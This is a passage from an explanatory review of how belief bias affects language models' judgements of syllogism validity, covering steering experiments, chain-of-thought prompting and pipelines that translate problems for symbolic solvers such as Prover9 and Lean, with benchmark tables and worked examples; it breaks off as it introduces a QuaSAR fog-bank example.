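| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Much of this spread probably comes from unbalanced groups rather than from belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of invented words as unbelievable, and as a result 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78% right in the first group and 26% in the second, a gap of 52 points. The formula in the first section would give this program a content effect of 0, because it only compares arguments of the same validity.

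If believability made no difference to a model's answers, the counts imply:

expected gap = 0.524 × (accuracy on invalid arguments − accuracy on valid arguments)

Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments but about 98% of the invalid ones. This general tendency to answer "invalid" is enough to produce a gap of 43 points, so the headline figure of 46.9 is weak evidence that belief affected its answers. Gemma 3 27B called most arguments valid. Its gap is negative but 11 points higher than that tendency alone would produce, so belief seems to have affected Gemma in the usual direction rather than in reverse.

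Across all 14 models, the lean accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. The remaining 4 points probably underestimate belief bias, because half of the arguments used invented words, where belief could have no effect.

Ability explains much of the rest of the spread. Six models had an overall accuracy above 95%, and none of them had a gap above 8 points, because a model that makes almost no mistakes cannot have a large gap. Size matters much less. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 0.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B had one of 31.6.

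Content bias is therefore common in language models but not unavoidable. The best models may still have it, because short syllogisms may be too easy to reveal it in them. The puddle question was likewise too easy to reveal a bias in the older models that showed one on syllogisms.

Results from 2026 show that the bias persists in newer small models. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models with a score that combines accuracy and bias:

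score = accuracy × (1 − difference in accuracy between "agree" and "conflict" arguments)

Their four groups were balanced, so a general tendency to give one answer does not distort the difference. Answering directly, Qwen3-14B scored 72.3 out of 100, Gemma-3-12B 79.4 and Ministral-14B 63.9. Older and smaller models from the same three families scored 50.8, 51.8 and 30.2. All six are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so we can't determine from these scores how biased the leading models are.

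Maraia and colleagues also replaced the nouns with letters. The score of the most biased model, Mistral-7B, rose from 30.2 to 85.0 because the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Models still made logical errors, with Mistral-7B accepting about 30% of the invalid letter arguments and Qwen-2.5-7B rejecting about 28% of the valid ones.

### A circuit for one kind of syllogism

These scores show that belief affects a model's answers, but they don't show how. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the components that GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, uses to complete a syllogism. The model had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are…". The right answer is C, and the tempting wrong answer is B.

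To find the components, the researchers ran the model on a normal argument and on a damaged one, in which a new letter replaced the second B. They then copied the internal activity of one component at a time from the normal run into the damaged run. If the copy moved the output back towards C, the component mattered. They describe the following process:

1. Early layers favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B earlier in the text and the model tends to repeat sequences.
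2. Several attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, register that B appears in both premises.
3. Another head uses this information to make B less likely.
4. Further heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C is now the most likely continuation.

Such a set of components is called a circuit. Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled the circuit's heads, but the model still performed well when they disabled all the other heads instead.

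The researchers then used real words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The circuit was still necessary, but other heads that encode world knowledge also contributed to the answer. In this account, the model has a mechanism that works for any content, and learned beliefs interfere with it.

The evidence for interference is less direct than the evidence for the circuit. The model only had to complete valid arguments, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression of the repeated term in larger models, including Llama and Qwen, but the contributions of individual heads became more complicated as model size increased.

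### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied the validity judgement itself, using 1,280 syllogisms and ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. A direction is a list of the same length that describes how the activations change as a property changes. To find the direction for validity, the researchers averaged the activations for arguments the model labelled valid and subtracted the average for those it labelled invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model labelled true or false.

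Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with two is enough to show the method:

| | Average activations |
|---|---|
| Arguments the model calls valid | (5, 4) |
| Arguments the model calls invalid | (1, 1) |
| **Validity direction** | **(4, 3)** |
| Statements the model calls true | (2, 6) |
| Statements the model calls false | (2, 1) |
| **Plausibility direction** | **(0, 5)** |

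Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the product of the two lengths. Both directions here have length 5, so the similarity is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its output changes. Suppose the invented model answers "valid" whenever its two numbers add up to more than 6. An argument with activations (2, 2) has a total of 4, so the model answers "invalid". Adding the plausibility direction gives (2, 7), which raises the total to 9 and changes the answer to "valid", although the argument is the same. Adding (5, −5), which has a similarity of only 0.14 to the validity direction, would leave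 the total at 4 and the answer "invalid".

In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail, the similarity between the directions for validity and plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a check, the researchers also found directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. The similarity of these to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so validity and plausibility do not overlap merely because every task has two possible answers.

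The overlap also helped predict the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect, after allowing for whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also tried steering the models. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in certain late layers reversed most validity judgements in nearly all the models. Steering with the validity direction also changed judgements about whether statements were true.

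This is good evidence that activity related to plausibility can change a verdict on validity. It is weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour, because the researchers always pushed the model away from its original answer, possibly harder than belief ever does naturally.

### Using steering to reduce the bias

If the overlap between validity and plausibility causes the bias, reducing its influence should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations over the whole plausibility task from its average activations over the whole validity task. They then added 1.5 times the resulting vector to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, but the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, so the model's mistakes now depended little on belief.

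The same vector is used for every argument, so it can't supply the answer to any particular one. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of the explanation. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best results. The 96.7% figure may also be a copying error, since the main results give the same figure for chain-of-thought prompting.

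An earlier study, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built its vector from the activations behind correct answers minus those behind wrong ones:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

The multiplier α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. The researchers tried values between −3 and 3 and reported the best one for each of eight small models. These are the results for five of them when they answered directly, without examples in the prompt:

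| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before (points) | Content effect after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The improvements are large, but it is less clear that they come from weakening the influence of belief. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the best α was negative, so these models did better when the researchers steered them away from the activations behind correct answers. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α improved it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to work partly by making the model more likely to answer "valid" or "invalid" in general. Their measure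 of the content effect also includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so correcting a general bias toward one answer would lower it even if belief influenced the model as much as before.

For models that did not respond, such as Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers let the sign of α depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the activations for a new argument with stored activations for labelled examples. If most of the nearest examples are valid, it steers the model towards answering "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose to 92.6% and the content effect fell to 4.0 points. But K-CAST in effect classifies the argument before it steers the model. Its success shows that the activations contain usable information about validity that the model's own answers don't fully reflect.

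The steering by Maraia and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They trained small networks to predict, from the activations for an ordinary argument, what the activations would be if letters replaced the nouns. Blending these predictions into the six models raised their average score from 58.1 to 97.0. All six became more accurate on ordinary arguments than they had been on arguments with letters, a larger gain than removing the content should produce. This is probably because the training used validity labels, so the networks also learned to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

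Steering can also harm performance on tasks other than syllogisms. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Valentino and colleagues' vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 62.2% to 52.2%. Maraia and colleagues found that their method harmed performance on factual subjects more than on reasoning subjects. Such harm is to be expected from suppressing content, which a model needs for most questions.

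### Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the bias

Chain-of-thought prompting reduces belief bias, often by a lot. In the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the average content effect fell from 0.23 with direct answers to 0.05 with step-by-step reasoning. The effect fell in nine models and stayed at about 0.06 in Qwen3-32B, which started with the least bias. Accuracy rose in all ten. Lampinen and colleagues had found a less consistent benefit in older models. It appeared mostly in large models and when the prompt included examples of exactly the right kind of reasoning.

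Maraia and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting as inadequate, but it mostly helped in their experiments. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 50.8 to 81.7 and Gemma-2-9B's from 51.8 to 69.9. Only Mistral-7B showed little improvement, going from 30.2 to 34.3. They prompted the models to ignore plausibility and to finish within a few sentences, so longer reasoning might have helped more. Poddar and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt did not improve accuracy, but the prompt also required a one-word reply, which left no room for visible reasoning.

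One of the chains that Maraia and colleagues collected shows how the bias can survive. The argument was:

All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. Therefore, no birds are cows.

The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The model called the argument valid and explained that a bird can't be a cow because a bird is not a mammal. That is true, but it is not in the premises. The model filled the gap in the argument with background knowledge about birds and presented the result as a deduction.

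A careful reader can find the mistake in the text, but can't tell from it whether the fact about birds led the model to answer "valid" or only justified an answer the model had already chosen.

None of these studies tested which of the two happens, because none altered the written steps to see whether the answer followed.

The internal measurements leave the same question open. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the validity and plausibility directions were about as similar with chain-of-thought prompting as without it, so reduced overlap can't explain why step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias. They measured activations only at the last position before the answer, not while the model was writing its steps. Pushing the activations along the plausibility direction at that position could still reverse the verdict after a full chain of thought. The written steps therefore don't completely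 determine the answer, but because the researchers changed the activations themselves, the experiment can't show how often a model's own beliefs override what it has written.

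## Translating the whole problem for a symbolic solver

In a solver pipeline, the language model translates the problem and a symbolic solver derives the answer, so the model's beliefs about dogs or penguins can affect the answer only through the translation. Two systems from 2023 established the approach, one mainly for arithmetic and one for logic.

### Faithful CoT: words and code together

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a chain of thought that alternates between ordinary language and code. The model splits the question into smaller ones, notes which of them depend on which, and gives the words or facts that support each. Under each smaller question, it writes code to answer it. A code interpreter then runs the whole text and outputs the answer.

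One demonstration in the prompt is about a grove of 15 trees. Workers plant some more, and the grove then has 21. With the comments reworded, the chain is:

```
# 1. How many trees were there at first? (stated in the question)
trees_begin = 15
# 2. How many were there afterwards? (stated in the question)
trees_end = 21
# 3. How many did the workers plant? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = trees_end - trees_begin
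```

The interpreter skips the lines that begin with # and computes 21 − 15 = 6.

Other kinds of question need other solvers. Questions about family relationships use a small program with rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson". Tasks for a kitchen robot use a planner that finds a series of actions leading to a stated goal. For a general-knowledge question such as "Would a pear sink in water?", the model has to supply the facts itself. It writes that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1, and the solver only compares the two numbers.

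Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They ran it with a single chain per question and with a majority vote over 40 chains. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

| Dataset | CoT | Faithful CoT | CoT, 40 chains | Faithful CoT, 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
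| SVAMP (word problems) | 77.3% | 83.4% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| MultiArith (word problems) | 96.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 80.0% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| SayCan (robot planning) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
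| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% | 79.8% | 65.2% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 45.7% | 71.9% |

With single chains, Faithful CoT did better on nine of the ten benchmarks. The largest gains were on dates and family relationships, where the rules are fixed and easy to get wrong. On GSM8K, the lead shrank from 9.0 points to 2.0 when both methods used voting over multiple chains, probably because voting removes many of the same arithmetic errors that an interpreter does. Faithful CoT was clearly worse on StrategyQA, where most of the difficulty is in knowing the facts.

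With GPT-4, Faithful CoT scored 95.0% on GSM8K, compared with 64.9% for chain-of-thought prompting in the same experiments. But Lyu and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published GPT-4 score of 92.0%, so most of the 30-point gap seems to come from a weak baseline.

When Codex wrote the same chains but predicted the final answer itself instead of using the solver, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. Deleting the comments and leaving only the code had almost no effect on GSM8K (72.8%), but it reduced accuracy on CLUTRR from 58.9% to 9.3%.

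### Logic-LM: premises for a theorem prover

In arithmetic, a program can usually follow the order of the story. Logic puzzles often require trying out cases and ruling them out, which is awkward to write as a series of commands. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, therefore had the model only describe the problem and left the whole derivation to a solver:

1. A language model translates the premises and the question into a formal language.
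2. A solver suited to the type of problem works out the result. The system has four: one that chains if–then rules, a prover for first-order logic called Prover9, one that assigns positions or values to objects, and Microsoft's Z3, which finds out whether a set of conditions can all hold together.
3. If the solver returns an error message, the model receives the message and its own faulty formulas and tries again.
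4. A set of rules or a language model turns the result back into an answer option.

In one puzzle, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She does not download *Black Mirror*, which is on Netflix. The task is to judge whether the statement "*Black Mirror* is popular" is true. GPT-4 translated each sentence correctly. The prover can derive "not binge-watched" from "not downloaded", and then "not popular", so the statement is false.

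Two of the five datasets, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, contain artificial deduction problems. FOLIO contains first-order logic problems that experts wrote in natural English, LogicalDeduction contains puzzles about putting objects in order, and AR-LSAT comes from the US law school admission test. The results are for GPT-4 before any errors were repaired. The last two columns show how many of the translations the solver could run and how often the ones that ran gave the right answer.

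| Dataset | Direct answer | CoT | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting is a relative figure for GPT-3.5, an older model. That model's average over the five datasets rose by about 9 percentage points, from 52.0% to 61.1%, and GPT-4's rose by about 5. The advantage was larger on problems that needed longer derivations, as expected if the solver does the deriving.

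PrOntoQA is the exception. GPT-4 did much better there by reasoning in words than by translating the problems for the solver, even though the solver could run every translation. Syntax errors therefore can't explain the 16.8% of solver answers that were wrong, so the formulas probably had the wrong meaning.

Another weakness is that on AR-LSAT, a set of law school problems, the solver could run only about a third of the translations. For the rest, Logic-LM used the model's ordinary chain-of-thought answer.

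### The canine argument in a prover

The argument from the first section was: not all canines are fish; no fish are mammals; therefore, every canine is a mammal. To find out whether a conclusion follows, a prover adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. With A for canine, B for fish and C for mammal, the three formulas are:

∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬B(x))

∀x (B(x) → ¬C(x))

∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬C(x))

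The third formula is the negated conclusion, that at least one canine is not a mammal. The argument would be valid if the three formulas contradicted each other, but they can all be true at once. Suppose a world contains only one object, a canine that is neither a fish nor a mammal. The first formula is true of this object, the second is true because there are no fish for it to apply to, and the third is true as well. Both premises hold and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. If the logic assumes that fish and mammals exist, we can add an ordinary fish and an ordinary non-canine mammal without changing the result.

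Nothing in this procedure depends on what "A" stands for. The solver would give the same verdict if A meant lizards.

The translation is where it can go wrong. Take the valid argument about penguins: some fish are penguins; all penguins are birds; therefore, some birds are fish. Suppose the model reverses the second premise and writes that all birds are penguins:

∀x (Bird(x) → Penguin(x))

The conclusion no longer follows from the formulas, because a fish could be a penguin without being a bird. The solver correctly rejects it, so the pipeline outputs "invalid" for a valid argument. Such reversals are common. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 errors on the family relationship problems and attributed 41% to a relationship written the wrong way round, such as "mother" for "daughter".

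An arithmetic example from the same paper looks even more convincing. Martin would lose 1.25 pounds a week by eating Cheerios for breakfast or gain 1.75 by eating donuts, and the question is how much his weight would differ between the two after five weeks. The right answer is (1.75 + 1.25) × 5 = 15 pounds. Codex wrote both numbers as positive and subtracted one from the other, so the interpreter computed 8.75 − 6.25 = 2.5.

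A content bias could enter in the same way. A model biased towards accepting the canine conclusion could add "all canines are mammals" to the formulas as background knowledge. The conclusion would then follow immediately, and the solver would report that the argument was valid, because it treats added premises the same as stated ones. The model that misjudged the argument about cows and birds in the previous section made the same mistake in words.

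### What the solver guarantees

In a solver pipeline, the model produces a formal text F from the question Q, and the solver computes the answer A from F:

p(F, A | Q) = p(F | Q) × p(A | F)

The last term is 1 for the answer that the solver computes from F and 0 for every other answer. Unlike the matching term for a chain of thought, it does not include Q. By construction, this rules out the shortcut from question to answer that makes a chain of thought unfaithful.

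The solver therefore guarantees that the answer follows from the formal text, but this guarantee does not cover the first term, p(F | Q). The formal text may not match the question, its facts may be false, and the model may have chosen them because it was already biased towards an answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque.

Lyu and colleagues give an example in which Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests. The solver derived this answer from the written statements, but one of them was the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. By the definitions in the first section, this explanation is faithful about the derivation but unsound. Lyu and colleagues also asked people to check chains that had led to correct answers. The reviewers judged 92% of the chains for word problems fully correct, but only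 66.7% of those for StrategyQA.

The guarantee in Faithful CoT doesn't cover the comments either, because the interpreter doesn't execute them. A comment may list two earlier results as dependencies of a step while the code uses only one. Lyu and colleagues estimate that between 1.0% and 8.9% of the chains for word problems broke at least one of their rules for keeping the listed dependencies consistent with each other and with the code. A reader who relies on the comments because they can't program would have no way to notice a mismatch with the code.

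Some pipelines also use the language model again at the end. Logic-LM does this when the formulas won't run, and on AQuA the model in Faithful CoT picks the answer option closest to the number that the interpreter computed. The solver must also work correctly. This is usually a safe assumption, although Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in the proof checker Lean that briefly allowed it to accept a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

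### Where translations fail

Syntax errors are the easiest to see. A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, or one that uses "Likes" with two arguments in one premise and only one in the next. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025), Prover9 could not process 341 of 2,040 translations of FOLIO problems, or about 17%. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 StrategyQA questions that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had answered correctly and Faithful CoT had not, and found that syntax errors were the most common type of error.

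Software can prevent many such errors. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, built a pipeline that blocks any next token the formal grammar does not allow. On StrategyQA, the share of questions without an answer fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.5%. That was still below the 60.6% accuracy of a small Llama model reasoning in words, and not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions.

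Accuracy on the questions that got an answer actually fell, from about 59% to 55%. The two versions used different models for the translation, so the grammar isn't the only possible cause. But attempts to repair syntax in other systems had similar results. When Logic-LM returned error messages to GPT-4, the share of FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy on those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Bansal and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a repair loop made more formulas run but lowered accuracy. A model can respond to a syntax error message by writing a well-formed formula that means something else. This may be worse for the user than a crash, because the error is no longer visible.

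Chen attributes most of the remaining gap to translations with the wrong meaning. In some cases, a date appeared as "1519" in one premise and "16th century" in another, so the solver could not compare them.

A related problem is that translations can omit common knowledge. If a translation uses "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another, Prover9 cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog unless another formula says so. Bansal and colleagues found that such gaps led the solver to answer "uncertain" when the question had a definite answer. A model reasoning in words fills these gaps with background knowledge, but this same tendency leads it to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions. Using a solver removes that bias but also loses the useful ability to fill gaps.

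Ordinary language can also be vague or ambiguous where a formula can't. In the family relationship problems, the grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law, but the solver's table of rules has to list one result. Even a mechanical conversion between two formal languages can change the meaning. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) describe a benchmark in which one conversion rule turns "if A, then B or C" into "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A statement that Ana takes the bus or the train to work would come to mean that she takes both. They kept only the problems whose converted version gave the expected answer when run. This filter removes many bad conversions but keeps any that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

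Running the system can also take a lot of computation. The pipeline that Bansal and colleagues tested translates each problem ten times and takes a majority vote, and repair loops add further calls to the model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the solver's search can also grow very quickly as problems become more complex.

Comparing independent translations can catch some errors of meaning. *SymDiag* (2026) produces two formal versions of each reasoning step and flags the steps where they disagree. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested a similar check in the opposite direction. GPT-4 turned symbolic problems into word problems, and 30 of the 245 that the researchers checked by hand (12.2%) did not match the original. Having GPT-4 translate each word problem back and comparing the answers caught 25 of the 30, but also rejected 7 good ones. About 2% of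 the problems that passed were still wrong. This check can't catch a misreading that the model repeats in both directions.

### More robust but less accurate

If a solver ignores content, changing the subject matter should have little effect on its answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 81 FOLIO problems and an adversarial variant of each. The variants swapped key nouns for implausible ones but kept the logic the same, so they should be no harder for a sound reasoner. They compared chain-of-thought prompting with LINC, a 2023 pipeline that translates each problem for the solver Prover9. Each method attempted every problem ten times, and a majority vote decided whether its answer was true, false or uncertain.

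| Model | CoT, original | CoT, altered | LINC, original | LINC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Changing the nouns lowered scores by an average of 9.6 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 1.5 points with LINC. None of LINC's differences was statistically significant. The drop with chain-of-thought prompting came mostly from Mistral, which lost about 26 points, and Llama, which lost about 20. The other three models were about as robust without a solver as with one.

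The meaning of the nouns in a problem doesn't affect the prover, so it can affect LINC's answers only through the formulas that the model writes. The small differences in LINC's results therefore suggest that implausible content did not distort the translations much. This evidence is indirect and comes from 81 problems, each worth 1.2 points, but the other studies don't test for bias in translation.

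LINC was more robust than chain-of-thought prompting but much less accurate. Altering the problems lowered the models' accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, but all five still did better that way than with LINC.

Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the two in a method called NSCoT, in which the model writes a sentence of reasoning about each premise before translating it. On a larger set of 204 unaltered FOLIO problems, average accuracy across the five models was 59.0% for LINC, 64.6% for NSCoT and 70.1% for chain-of-thought prompting, so the added reasoning closed about half the gap. On the 81 smaller problems, the added reasoning did not help on average, though NSCoT stayed about as robust as LINC.

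These results seem to contradict Logic-LM, which beat chain-of-thought prompting on FOLIO by 8 points with GPT-4, but the experiments differed. GPT-4 was probably a better translator than models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Logic-LM also used a chain-of-thought answer whenever its formulas failed, whereas LINC got no credit if all ten translations failed. Logic-LM's chain-of-thought baseline had only one attempt per problem.

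### Whether translation is still the bottleneck

Language models have become much better at writing formal text since 2023. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days in 2026, using Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American.

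When a checker verifies a language model's proof, mistakes in the proof do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker will reject nonsense and the model will have to try again. But the checker does not test whether the theorem states what was intended, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Translating the statement correctly is a small problem for famous theorems, because the statement is short and already agreed on. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The difficult problems on Lean's public leaderboard also come with their statements already formalised, so they test proving rather than translation from English.

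Software is an intermediate case. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") that Claude derived the formal specifications from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed code large numbers of inputs to see whether it fails. Someone had therefore already expressed in code what should not happen. The proofs cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that where no such tests exist, a person must first define how the program should behave.

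An experiment by Anthropic suggests how difficult that step remains. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code obeyed its rules. The model found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, but 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code. The comparison with a solver pipeline is loose, because the proofs were not machine-checked and the rules came from code instead of English. Still, the reasoning was the same in both conditions, and most of the difference in results came from having to work out what to prove.

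Specialists have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve* (2026) describes a system for proving which language model produced a reply. The system exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code. Its developers do not promise that the three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system whose makers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The proofs had established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

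Some evidence suggests that current models write good specifications when a task is clear. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of a 2026 study of programming problems, 98.8% of Claude's specifications were "arguably valid", and 81.3% also passed a stricter test for equivalence with a reference specification. The gap shows that people can disagree about what counts as a correct translation even when the problem is about code.

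Everyday questions are harder to translate because they have no agreed formal version. To formalise "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model has to decide that using something requires being alive after its invention, then find when Aristotle died and when the laptop was invented. It has then done most of the reasoning, and the solver only compares two numbers. A faster or more reliable prover would not help much with such a question, but a better translator might. The studies by Chen and by Bansal and colleagues used much smaller models than the leading ones of late 2026, so they can't show how far translation has improved. The leading models have also become better at reasoning in words, so a solver may add little accuracy even if the translation is perfect. It would still ensure that the answer came from the written formulas, which is most useful to someone who can read them and compare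 them with the question.

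## QuaSAR: formalising only part of the problem

In QuaSAR (Quasi-Symbolic Abstract Reasoning), the language model writes a partly symbolic version of the problem and then works out the answer itself, without a solver. It can therefore still reach an answer if the translation has gaps.

### Why symbols might help

Ranaldi and colleagues expect symbols to separate a problem's content from the inference needed to solve it. A model that has replaced "mammal" with a symbol should rely less on information about mammals from its training. Symbols should also reduce ambiguity, because each one has a stated meaning.

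Part of this argument comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who proposed in 1981 that an explanation shows how seemingly unrelated observations follow from the same regularity. Explanations therefore reuse the same argument patterns, which we can find by replacing the particular things and properties in an explanation with abstract symbols. The theory of gravity, for example, provides a pattern that explains both why objects fall and why celestial bodies attract each other.

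Word problems have patterns too. A problem about a pump that drops to half speed after an hour has the same pattern as one about a fog bank that slows in the same way. A model that works from the pattern should solve both equally well.

Kitcher's theory is about what makes something an explanation, though, not how a reasoner finds an answer, so it doesn't show that writing symbols makes a language model reason from the pattern instead of from its associations. The experiment by Maraia and colleagues is more relevant, because replacing nouns with letters almost removed Mistral-7B's belief bias. But the researchers replaced the nouns before the model saw the argument, whereas with QuaSAR the model reads the original wording first.

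### From three parts to four

An ordinary chain of thought consists of a question, reasoning and an answer, (Q, R, A). Ranaldi and colleagues add a part S, writing a QuaSAR solution as (Q, S, R, A), where S = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They define S as a chain of instructions for formalising the relevant parts of the problem, but they also use s₁ to s₄ to label the four pieces of text that the model writes. Since s₃ is the explanation and s₄ is the answer, S overlaps with R and A. Leang, Gema and Cohen (2024) use the same notation more tidily in *CoMAT*, where all four parts of S come before the reasoning.

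It is simplest to treat a QuaSAR solution as four texts that the model writes in order:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | Q) = p(s₁ | Q) × p(s₂ | Q, s₁) × p(s₃ | Q, s₁, s₂) × p(s₄ | Q, s₁, s₂, s₃)

Here s₁ is the abstraction, s₂ the formalisation, s₃ the explanation and s₄ the answer. When the model writes its explanation, it can therefore draw on the abstraction and the formalisation as well as the question. Because Q still appears in every term, QuaSAR may make the shortcut from question to answer less likely, but it can't rule it out as a solver pipeline can.

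### What the prompt asks for

The whole method fits in one prompt, which contains four instructions and the question but no worked example.

1. **Abstraction.** The model identifies the relevant predicates (properties and relations), variables and constants. It writes a list of symbols and explains each in English.
2. **Formalisation.** The model restates the question using the symbols on its list, including any constraints. It usually writes equations with short connecting sentences.
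3. **Explanation.** The model makes sure that the formalisation is correct and then solves the problem in numbered steps.
4. **Answering.** The model writes "The answer is" and a short answer. This makes the answer easy for marking software to find.

### The fog-bank problem

Ranaldi and colleagues print a full solution by GPT-4o to the following problem, slightly reworded here:

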